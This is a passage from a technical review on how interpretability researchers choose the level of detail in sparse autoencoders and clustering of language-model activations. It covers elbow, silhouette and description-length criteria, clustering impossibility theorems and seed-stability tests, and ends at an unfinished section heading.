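Venhoff and colleagues have a good reply to much of this, which is that the taxonomy is a tool for a different experiment. They used it to build a hybrid of a base model and a thinking model. For every category they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, makes it more likely to produce the thinking model's next token. The hybrid then writes its answer one token at a time:

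1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the SAE reads the thinking model's activation, and the most active latent gives the category.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, at a strength set by a small trained network, and the base model writes the token.

The measure of success is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes:

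recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, for example, one base model was right 61.1% of the time, its thinking version 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap. An earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, reported recovery of up to 91%. The broader 2026 version found that recovery differed with how the thinking models were trained. It averaged about 76% over three sets of problems for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, but only about 10% for four models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

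The team tested which parts of the hybrid matter, using two of the models trained by reinforcement learning. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Picking the category at random reduced the recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

So the vectors carry real information, and using the right one at the right moment matters, but this doesn't show that the categories are the right ones. Each vector was trained for its own category, so shuffling them would probably also do harm with many other ways of dividing the sentences, such as by school subject. The team did not replace the taxonomy with another in any of its checks. A direct test would train new vectors for dictionaries of 5, 15 and 50 latents, for the hand-made list of four behaviours and for an arbitrary division of the activations. If recovery peaked at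 15, that would be a reason to prefer 15 that didn't depend on whether people could name the result.

The finding that a base model needs only occasional nudges to recover much of what reinforcement learning adds depends little on whether the taxonomy is sound, so it lends little support to any particular number of categories. The number of categories in use may also differ from the number in the dictionary. For one of the imitation-trained models, two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", accounted for 99% of the steering on the 500 problems.

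The taxonomy matters more for the comparison between the two kinds of training. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the difference in recovery must come from the vectors, and part of their argument is that the taxonomies were of similar quality for both kinds of model. They cite the scores from their search over sizes, but those are rescaled to each model's own best and worst, so they can't show that one model's taxonomy is as good as another's.

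### The same premise and 2,048 latents

Other researchers have used far larger dictionaries on the same kind of data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a method called RISE in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*. They too work with steps about a sentence long and reason that behaviours such as reflection are much simpler than language as a whole and need only a small dictionary, but they settled on 2,048 latents. Their main model is one of the nine that Venhoff and colleagues studied. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) went further still, using separate SAEs for answers with and without written reasoning.

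| Study | What one activation covers | Latents in each SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | A sentence, averaged over its tokens | 5–15 in the chosen taxonomies |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reasoning step, read at the token that separates steps | 2,048 |
| *Thinking vs. NoThinking* | A single token | 65,536 |

Single tokens vary in more ways than averaged sentences do, which could justify some of the range. That can't easily justify the factor of more than 130 between the first two rows, which share a model and a rough text length, so the idea that reasoning is simpler than language evidently doesn't determine a number.

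Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem in support of their approach. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of true directions, the columns of a matrix W, plus some noise. Under further conditions on the directions and their strengths, the trained decoder satisfies

W_dec ≈ W·Π·D

where Π only reorders the columns and D only rescales them. A match of this form requires the SAE to have exactly as many latents as there are true directions. The theorem therefore takes the right dictionary size as given, and can't be a reason for choosing 2,048.

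With so many latents, human judgment enters through the choice of which latents to report rather than the size of the dictionary. After training, Zhang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, label each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. They found the latents most active on each kind of step and marked them on a two-dimensional map of all the latents. The reflection and backtracking latents each gathered in a fairly small region.

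That pattern might not have appeared, so it is evidence that the labels correspond to something in the activations. But it doesn't show that the model divides reasoning into these three kinds. The team measured only modest separation between reflection and backtracking, and much more between either of them and the rest. Someone who had started with a single label for both, such as "second thoughts", might have been just as satisfied with the map.

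The labels return when the team steers the model. They set aside latents that responded to several behaviours, averaged the ones specific to reflection into a single vector w of length one, and removed that direction from each activation h:

h′ = h − w(w · h)

This reduced reflection, and strengthening the direction increased it. Zhang and colleagues had criticised earlier steering methods for averaging activations by predefined human labels. Their SAE learned its latents without supervision, but they also used a predefined human label to choose which latents to average into the reflection vector.

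They also report finding behaviours beyond human supervision, and give confidence as their example. As they point out, confidence is hard to mark word by word, so an SAE may well be a better way to find it than a labelled dataset. But confidence is a familiar human category, and the team chose to look for it.

### A thousand clusters of words

Researchers made the same kind of choice on earlier models and documented it more fully. Sajjad and colleagues, who compared clusters of word activations with linguistic categories in seven models, first tried two standard rules for setting the number of clusters, k. The elbow method gave no stopping point, and as k rose, many clusters had fewer than five words. The silhouette method selected ten clusters for about 250,000 activations, an average of 25,000 per cluster.

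Sajjad and colleagues rejected both answers, tried eight values from 200 to 1,600, and picked 1,000 as a balance between too many small clusters and too few large ones. They say 1,000 may not be the best value. They rejected ten, although ten broad clusters might accurately describe the largest divisions in the activations. Clusters that broad would be of little use to someone who wants to compare them with plural nouns and comparative adjectives.

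The team also had a good reason to avoid very large values of k. A cluster that contains only "good" and "great" will match the category "adjective", and many such clusters produce what they call "high but wrong alignment scores". If 30% of words are singular nouns, two words drawn at random will both be singular nouns 9% of the time, but five words will all be singular nouns only 0.2% of the time. Chance matches are therefore a serious worry for tiny clusters but a minor one for an average cluster at k = 1,000, which holds about 25 distinct words.

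Sajjad and colleagues matched as many as 72.4% of one model's clusters to human categories, but they give no chance rate for comparison. Random groups of words would surely score far lower. Clusters built from spelling alone would be a more demanding comparison, because the human categories include shared strings of letters. Up to 48% of the clusters in one model matched on that basis. The team found more of these matches in the two multilingual models, and attributes them to the way those models break words into many small pieces. It attributes the same models' higher overall match rates to training on several languages, which it thinks teaches a model more linguistic properties. But the 72.4% comes from one of these models, so shared fragments of spelling, which often have no linguistic meaning, may account for part of it.

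To test whether the choice of k mattered, the team repeated the analysis with 600 clusters. The pattern across layers stayed much the same, with spelling more prominent in the lower layers and grammar higher up. This supports the claim about layers, but it is weaker support for the percentages, which the team reports only for k = 1,000. Also, 600 is much closer to 1,000 than the silhouette method's ten is.

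Sajjad and colleagues also adjusted the human categories. Merging fine parts of speech into coarse ones raised the share of clusters that matched a part of speech from 13% to 42% in one version of BERT, and raised the highest total for any model to 81%. They also let a cluster count as explained if it mixed several parts of speech. Allowing up to three raised the share in the same version of BERT from 13% to 38%, but 48 tags can form 17,296 different sets of three, so a cluster has many more chances to fit one. Changing the taxonomy until it fits the clusters is as much of a search as changing k.

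Dalvi and colleagues, who used the same method on BERT, wanted to avoid human categories altogether. They warned that studying predefined concepts gives a narrow view of what a model knows and lets human bias affect which concepts are chosen. They then asked three annotators whether each of 279 clusters was meaningful, and the answer was yes for 243 (87%). Some clusters made distinctions well beyond standard grammatical tags. For example, one held decimal numbers used as percentages, and a neighbouring cluster held decimal numbers used for sums of money.

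The clustering method builds a tree, so each cluster has another cluster that it would merge with next. The annotators also judged whether the two together could form a meaningful group. They said yes in 142 of 187 cases (76%). American rock bands and British rock bands are each a sensible group, and so are rock bands as a whole. If people can name most of the clusters at one level and most of the merged clusters at the level above, we can't use their ability to name clusters to determine which level is the model's own.

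Later work adjusts the number of clusters for each task. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) used clusters to explain individual predictions. They set k to 600 for tagging parts of speech and detecting toxic comments, and to 400 for judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adjusting k this way is sensible for a tool, and they don't present either value as a fact about the models.

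### Known lists as a yardstick

Researchers can also use human categories explicitly to test the method. If they already know that a model has certain information, an SAE that doesn't capture it is incomplete. Using the categories this way isn't circular, provided the conclusion is about the SAE and not about how the model organises its information.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied small language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, but linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from their activations. For chess, the team listed 768 properties, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, such as "white knight on f3". They also listed strategic properties, such as pins, which they chose based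 on their own knowledge of the game and earlier research.

Their first score, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the results:

coverage = average over properties g of [highest F1 of any latent for g]

The second, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to find latents that, when active, correctly indicate a property at least 95% of the time. It then predicts that a property is present whenever any of that property's latents is active, and checks the predictions on another 1,000 games.

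Granularity affects the two scores differently. The table shows the difference for "white knight on f3", assuming each latent behaves perfectly within its own range.

| What the SAE has learned | Coverage for this property | Board reconstruction for this property |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for a white knight on f3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four latents, each for a different quarter of the positions with a white knight on f3 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
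| One latent for a white knight on either f3 or c3, equally common and never together | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Coverage penalises latents that are narrower or broader than the properties on the list. Board reconstruction gives credit for narrow latents, because several can combine to detect one property, but not for broad ones. Choosing a dictionary size by coverage would therefore tend to reproduce the list's level of detail, while choosing by board reconstruction could lead to a much finer dictionary, even though both measures use the same 768 properties.

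Karvonen and colleagues warn that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions", and these can matter even for a board game. Suppose an Othello model tracked discs as "mine" and "my opponent's", from the point of view of whoever moves next. A latent for "mine on e3" would mean a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's. An SAE that captured the model's own categories perfectly would then score poorly against a list of black and white discs.

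Ordinary language has no rulebook that lists every concept, but some subjects have something close. A researcher could, for example, count how many chemical elements have their own latent in dictionaries of different sizes. An SAE reduces its average error most by representing what is common in its training text, so oxygen should get a latent at a much smaller dictionary size than ytterbium. If the model can answer questions about ytterbium but the dictionary has no latent for it, the researcher has learned that the dictionary is too small for concepts that rare.

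This makes a list of elements fairly useful for estimating how large a dictionary must be to capture concepts of a given frequency, but much less useful for finding out what else the dictionary contains or lacks. For example, one of the GPT-2 dictionaries had a latent for the phrase "make sure", which researchers are unlikely to include in any list they write.

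## Criteria that choose the level of detail without labels

One way to keep human categories out of the choice is to use a formula that needs the activations but no labels. Four are common: reconstruction error against sparsity, the elbow, the silhouette and description length. For each, somebody still has to supply a number or an assumption.

### Reconstruction error against sparsity

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, the average number of latents active at once. An SAE is better if it has a lower error at the same L0, or a lower L0 at the same error. Wider dictionaries tend to do better on this comparison because they offer more specialised latents. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression* that, at the extreme, a dictionary has one latent for every activation, so L0 is 1 and the error is zero. Such a dictionary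 is a lookup table and doesn't show what different activations have in common.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, ran into this problem with DINOv3, a large image model. Reconstruction kept improving as they widened the dictionary or let more units be active, so it gave them no stopping point. They instead used tasks to decide how much error was tolerable. They made the model's activations gradually coarser and tested how well a fixed probe could still use them. Performance on classifying images and dividing them into regions barely dropped until the coarse activations explained only about 80% of the variance in the originals. For depth estimation, they had to explain about 90% to keep 95% of the accuracy. The tolerable error therefore depends on which tasks people choose.

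### The elbow

The elbow method looks for a bend in the curve of total squared distance against k, but the curve bends even when there are no clusters. If points lie evenly along a line, k-means cuts the line into k equal pieces, which reduces the total to 1/k² of its value at k = 1. A total of 100 falls to about 25, 11, 6 and 4 as k goes from 2 to 5, and a reader could easily see an elbow in the plot at two or three.

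*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) shows that elbow plots for evenly spread data and for a single round cloud look much like the plot for three clear clusters. Schubert also used artificial data to test formulas that several researchers have proposed for choosing the number of clusters automatically. All of the formulas correctly identified three well-separated clusters, but none gave the right number for 25 blobs or recognised that evenly spread data had no clusters.

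The result can also depend on which values of k the researcher tries. One formula, Kneedle, found three overlapping clusters when the search stopped at k = 10, but five when it continued to 25. Schubert particularly objects to rescaling the curve to its observed minimum and maximum, because extending the search then changes the shape of the curve. Venhoff and colleagues rescaled their scores this way before using an elbow to choose the number of reasoning categories. Searching beyond 50 categories might have moved the elbow.

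### The silhouette

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a score for each point. Let a be the point's average distance from the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette score near 1 means that a point fits its cluster well, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster. A point alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The researcher averages the scores over all points and picks the number of clusters, k, with the highest average.

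Five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 4, 5 and 20. With two clusters, {0, 1, 4, 5} and {20}, the point at 0 has a = (1 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3.33 and b = 20, so s = 0.83.

| Point | Two clusters: {0, 1, 4, 5} and {20} | Three clusters: {0, 1}, {4, 5} and {20} |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The silhouette chooses two clusters. But if the last point moves from 20 to 10, the average for two clusters drops to 0.45, while the average for three stays at 0.60. The silhouette then separates {0, 1} from {4, 5}, although none of those four points has moved. Similarly, adding a few sentences about tax law to the twelve sentences about feelings could reduce the number of groups that the silhouette finds among the feelings.

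The silhouette also can't show that there is only one cluster, because calculating b requires a second one. In Schubert's tests, it gave four clusters for evenly spread data and three for a single round cloud. The two clusters it gave for the emotion comments are the fewest it can give. Rousseeuw recommends it for people who want compact, clearly separated clusters, so choosing it involves deciding what counts as a cluster.

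One of Rousseeuw's examples shows that a criterion that uses no labels can still select human categories. Political science students in Belgium rated how different twelve countries were from each other. The silhouette was highest for three clusters, which were roughly the Western, the developing and the communist countries. The method wasn't given those categories, but the students who supplied the ratings knew them. A language model's activations might similarly reflect the categories of the people who wrote its training text.

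### Description length

Under the minimum description length principle, a decomposition is a way of compressing data, and the best one needs the fewest bits in total. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, used this principle to set the size of dictionaries for small image patches. They added up the bits for the dictionary, for the strengths of its entries in each patch and for the remaining errors, then removed any entry that increased the total. For a collection of ordinary photographs, this left about 250 entries.

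Unlike the silhouette, this approach can show that there are no separate clusters. Schubert tested a related criterion, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which also rewards a closer fit and penalizes extra clusters. A corrected version found one cluster in the evenly spread data, one in the round cloud and all 25 blobs. An earlier version, with a flawed formula, divided the evenly spread data into the maximum number of clusters the search allowed, or close to it.

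Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the principle to SAEs. Imagine sending a token's activation to a friend who already has the dictionary. You have to say which latents are active and how strongly. Identifying one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits, and giving its strength takes B bits, so

bits per token ≤ L0 · (B + log₂ D)

A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents to reach the same accuracy, but each one takes more bits to identify. The total number of bits can therefore be lowest at an intermediate dictionary size, whereas choosing by sparsity alone favours the wider dictionary.

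They illustrated the formula with GPT-2, using 7 bits for each strength. The table compares the published figures with what the formula gives.

| What you send | Calculation | Result | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 active latents out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| The raw activation, 768 numbers | 768 × 7 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent out of 50,257¹²⁸, one for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 | 13,993 |

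The last published figure is wrong. It equals 7 × 1,999, but the formula adds those two numbers. With the correct sum, the SAE still needs the fewest bits, but the two extremes swap ranks, and the SAE's advantage over the lookup table shrinks from a factor of ten to 1.4.

The SAE would almost certainly lose that smaller advantage if it also had to send the detail it misses at the precision of the raw activation. Its message captures only 93% of the variance in the activation, while Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the other two as exact, which they acknowledge makes the comparison slightly unfair. The corrected figure leaves 601 bits for the missing detail, less than one bit for each of the activation's 768 numbers.

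The formula also omits the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues reason that you send it only once, so it adds a negligible number of bits per token with enough data. The SAE's dictionary would add about 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But a lookup table that memorised only the activations for those tokens would need 37 bits per token by the formula, far fewer than the SAE, and its dictionary would add another 5,376. Minimising description length therefore rules out memorising the data only if the total includes the dictionary, as it did in Ramírez and Sapiro's version.

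### When splitting saves bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also use description length to decide when a feature should split. Suppose a model has two features, A and B, each either present or absent. An SAE could have one latent for each and use both when A and B occur together. Or it could have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". As with the coloured shapes, both designs give the same reconstruction, and the one with three latents has a lower L0.

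The number of bits depends on how often A and B occur together. For a latent that is active with probability p, the average cost of saying whether it is active is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table applies this to two features that are each present in 10% of inputs.

| How often A and B occur together | Two latents | Three latents | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs, as expected by chance | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits | Two |
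| 8% of inputs | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits | Three |

Splitting starts to save bits when the two features occur together in about 2.5% of inputs. This rule is sensible because a combination that occurs often should arguably have its own latent. "Blue square" would get one only if blue things were square more often than expected by chance.

But the rule depends on describing each latent separately. A code that used the fact that "A only" and "both" never occur together would need the same number of bits for either dictionary, because the dictionaries contain the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues deliberately exclude such codes. They argue that people can't keep track of how thousands of latents interact, so an explanation is useful only if each latent makes sense by itself. The preference for two latents over three therefore comes partly from the limits of human readers.

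Changing the code can also change which dictionary is best. An ordinary SAE might represent animals with one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a code arranged as a tree, which specifies "bird" only after "animal", always needs fewer bits than this and keeps the broad category. Ramírez and Sapiro explain in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) that choosing how to count bits amounts to choosing a probability model for the data. They call their method parameter-free, which is fair in that users have no settings to tune, but they still had to choose that model.

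### From handwritten digits to larger models

The best evidence for using description length to choose the level of detail comes from a small experiment. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. The narrow SAEs, which used many latents at once, learned dots and small fragments. The very wide ones learned something close to whole digits from the training set. The SAE with the shortest description length learned pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

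People would describe handwriting in terms of strokes, but nothing in the calculation favoured strokes, so the match was a real test. It was an informal one, because the researchers identified the strokes by looking at a sample of latents. They also had to set the tolerable error before comparing dictionaries. A looser tolerance might have led them to a different dictionary, and they report results for only one tolerance.

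Fel and colleagues later used description length on DINOv3, including the dictionary and the remaining error in the total. To find out how large a unit should be, they tested both single directions and blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on together. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions at every dictionary width and sparsity they tested, and the best block size fell slightly as the dictionary grew. In a separate measurement that supports this range, they allowed blocks of up to 16 directions, and the average block used only about three.

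This affects how many concepts a researcher will count. In an older image model, InceptionV1, ordinary SAE latents each responded to curves within a narrow range of angles, while one block covered curves at every angle. A researcher would therefore find many curve concepts by counting latents but only one by counting blocks.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets a training loss in similar terms and uses it to compress the image representations of models that handle both images and text. Part of the loss is a penalty for each dictionary entry in use, so training can discard entries whose benefit is smaller than the penalty. Neither study used description length to choose how many latents to give a language model, the choice that Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 figures leave most uncertain.

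### Why disentanglement needs assumptions

Researchers in the neighbouring field of disentanglement have tested more thoroughly whether anyone can choose good settings without labels. Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each unit tracks one factor behind the data, such as the colour or position of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning such a representation from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data.

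A simple case shows why. Suppose that colour, z₁, and size, z₂, vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now define two mixtures:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. A world built from colour and size would produce exactly the same pictures as one built from u and v, so we can't work out which pair is the real one from any amount of unlabelled data. More generally, the theorem shows that any set of independent factors with a smooth enough distribution has infinitely many alternatives that mix every factor into every unit and fit the data equally well.

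They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each, 50 random seeds and seven sets of images. Because they knew the true factors, they could check whether they could identify the models that had separated those factors from scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error. They found no clear pattern. The method and its setting together explained 59% of the variation in how well the factors were separated, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

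They also used labels to choose a setting on one set of images, then applied it to another. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time. When they also changed the measure of success, the figure fell to 54.9%, barely better than chance. Reusing a dictionary size that worked well on another model might be no more reliable, although they did not test SAEs.

Locatello and colleagues leave open that the task is possible, because real data may have structure that methods with the right assumptions can exploit. They ask researchers to state those assumptions openly. One candidate is sparsity, the assumption that most scenes involve only a few things. Peng and colleagues imagine a tiny vocabulary for everyday scenes, in which the invented word "sidewalktree" might save space. Describing a tree with no sidewalk would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and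 "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon become the better choice. If scenes are sparse, mixing the factors makes descriptions longer, and the mixtures no longer fit as well as the separate factors. This answers the theorem well, but it replaces the human choice with an assumption about the model that could be false.

The experiments also used only models with ten units, so they tested the choice of method and setting but not the choice of the number of units. The images were simple, and the methods were older ones that don't rely on sparsity.

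### Why no clustering method can have everything

In 2002, Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved a result that bears directly on granularity. It concerns three properties that people might want from any clustering method:

- Scale-invariance: multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the clusters.
- Richness: for every possible grouping of the points, some set of distances produces it.
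- Consistency: moving points closer to others in their cluster, and further from those in other clusters, doesn't change the clusters.

No method has all three properties. Suppose a method puts the twelve sentences into two groups under one set of distances, and into four groups that subdivide those two under another. If we take the first set and shrink the distances within each of the four subgroups almost to zero, the method must still return two groups, by consistency. If we then multiply every distance by a large enough number, it must still return two, by scale-invariance. But the distances are now smaller within each subgroup and larger between subgroups than in the second set, so by consistency the method must also return four.

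A method that satisfies scale-invariance and consistency can therefore never return both a grouping and a finer version of it, so researchers have to choose the level of detail some other way. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other until a stopping rule applies.

| When to stop joining | Number that somebody supplies | Property lost |
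|---|---|---|
| At k clusters | k | Richness |
| When the next gap exceeds a fixed distance | The distance | Scale-invariance |
| When the next gap exceeds a fixed share of the largest distance | The share | Consistency |

Most critics have objected to consistency, because a method can reasonably start reporting the four subgroups if they become very tight. Kleinberg anticipated this and considered a weaker version, which lets clusters break into smaller ones. The three properties still conflict, but some methods satisfy the weaker version and scale-invariance and can produce every grouping except the one that puts each point in its own cluster.

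*High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) describes other proposals, which set rules for measures of clustering quality instead of clustering methods, or use the properties to classify methods without requiring all of them. *Towards Continuous Consistency Axiom* (2022) notes that Kleinberg defined a weaker form of richness for methods like k-means, which requires only that a method can produce every grouping into exactly k clusters. This makes sense for k-means, but it assumes that k has already been chosen.

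Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) show in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that the conflict disappears if a method returns a whole tree of nested clusters. The tree can contain both the two groups and the four subgroups, so the method doesn't have to choose between them. But infinitely many methods satisfy all three conditions, and many of them give trees that contradict each other. Several standard methods don't satisfy them, including the common rule of merging the two groups whose union adds least to the spread.

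Kuroda and colleagues also prove that any finite collection of qualifying methods agrees on the clusters that are separated widely enough. Researchers can therefore be cautious by reporting the whole tree and putting the most trust in groups with large gaps around them. Activations for emotions may not contain many such groups, since the clusters matched the 28 labels poorly.

### Choosing for a purpose

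Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson (2009), in *Clustering*, reject the search for a universal criterion. Like Hennig, they hold that a clustering is good or bad only for a particular use. They add that for any score that ranks one method above a rival, somebody can invent another score that ranks the rival higher. In the published version (von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon, 2012), they write that trying to develop optimal methods for every domain is attempting the impossible.

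Even artificial data may have more than one useful number of clusters. Schubert generated a dataset from 25 blobs, so 25 seems to be the correct answer. The silhouette score was highest at 21 clusters because touching blobs were merged. Another measure improved most at eight clusters, where the broad layout became clear. Schubert accepts that both eight and 25 could be useful.

When clustering is one step in a larger system, Guyon and colleagues recommend choosing whatever makes the whole system work best. If songs are grouped to recommend music, it doesn't matter whether the groups mean anything. Hatua and colleagues similarly chose dictionary sizes by measuring how precisely a model could forget one author, which requires no claim about the model's own level of detail. They kept the SAE design and training settings the same at every size so that differences in forgetting would come mainly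 from the size.

However, choosing the level of detail to suit a purpose can bring human categories back. In that experiment, people chose "this author" as the thing to forget, so the result shows which size suits that task, not that the model organises its knowledge by author.

Guyon and colleagues quote the biologist James Farris, who complained about this kind of reasoning in 1981. Farris wrote that taxonomists picked whichever clustering method agreed with their views, then claimed that an objective method had confirmed those views. He doubted the value of a method "chosen primarily for its failure to contradict preconceptions".

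The level of detail is harder to choose when a researcher wants to explore how a model organises its activations, because there is no larger system whose performance could settle the choice. Guyon and colleagues doubt that any formula could measure how useful an exploration was. They also set a stricter statistical standard for exploration than for practical uses. A music recommender can work well even if the clusters come out differently every time, but a researcher who wants to learn something from the clusters needs evidence that similar ones would appear in another sample.

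## Stability tests

Finding similar clusters in another sample is one form of stability, which is the degree to which a unit reappears when a researcher reruns the procedure with something changed. K-means starts from randomly placed centres and SAE training from random weights, so some units may exist only because of how one run began. Stability tests can find such units without using labels. Researchers can change four things:

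| What changes | What it suggests if a unit doesn't reappear |
|---|---|
| The random seed | Several solutions fit about equally well, and chance picked this one |
| The sample of text | The unit reflects accidents of the first sample, or the sample was too small |
| The size (k or the dictionary size) | The unit exists only at one level of detail |
| The method | The unit comes from an assumption of the method, such as the preference of k-means for compact groups |

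Tests that vary size or method have had mixed results. Many latents in Peng and colleagues' SAEs persisted across dictionary sizes, but the emotion families in Iyer and colleagues' clusters were less clear under another clustering method. Most of the recent stability tests on SAEs have varied the random seed.

### Different seeds, different latents

The usual starting point is *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, in which Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order but different starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other, one to one, to maximize total cosine similarity. It did this once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave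 it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the roughly 33,000 latents passed. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% passed. After the team trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some latents that appeared in one SAE but not in a second were easy to describe, including one for abbreviations in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A latent with a convincing name may therefore be missing from the next training run.

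The percentages depend heavily on the matching rule. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied two rules to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. They found matches for 48% of latents with a rule that compares only decoder directions, but for fewer than 2% with the stricter rule that Paulo and Belrose used. Latents that point in different directions can still be active on much the same inputs, so *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, also compares patterns of activity.

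### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these seed tests in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and at most 64 active at once. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures imply that the remaining 38% reappeared in roughly 60% of runs on average.

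The unstable latents tended to respond to spelling. A language model described each latent, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tor", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 distinguished the two kinds from the descriptions alone 88% of the time.

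The team tested which latents matter by switching off groups of them and measuring how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm than removing the stable ones.

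### A real region with arbitrary borders

The twelve sentences suggest that unstable latents may reflect real structure rather than noise. Suppose the model represents each sentence with three perpendicular directions of equal strength: pleasant or unpleasant, agitated or quiet, and family or work. One run might learn a latent for each end of each direction, six in all. Another might learn the eight combinations, such as "unpleasant, agitated and about family". Each combination has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of its parts. At a threshold of 0.7, no latent would reappear, although both dictionaries describe the same three-dimensional region.

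With only two directions, the test would make the opposite error. "Unpleasant and agitated" has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with "unpleasant", just above the 0.7 threshold. Every latent would count as reappearing even if one run had learned the simple feelings and the other had learned the combinations. A match at 0.7 therefore doesn't guarantee that two runs divided the material equally finely.

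Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of shared regions in GPT-2. The main directions among one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. A classifier trained to identify unstable latents in one SAE by their directions worked about as well on another. They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, even though the planes found in different runs matched much better than chance.

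The region in GPT-2 is large. By the team's measure, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the activation's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random region of that size would capture about 60% of the variance in random directions, so the classifier is more persuasive evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

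Where the explanation does hold, the region is a property of the model, but its division into units is arbitrary because another run would divide it differently. A researcher could report that GPT-2 keeps information about spelling there, but not that it has separate units for "Tor" and "Tro". The number of latents in the region shows how finely the dictionary divides it, not how finely the model does.

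Stability does not identify one best dictionary size either. The table gives the share of stable latents in three of the settings the team tried, with the highest figure in each row in bold.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | **39%** |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | **57%** | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | **68%** | 63% | 51% |

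### Changing the text

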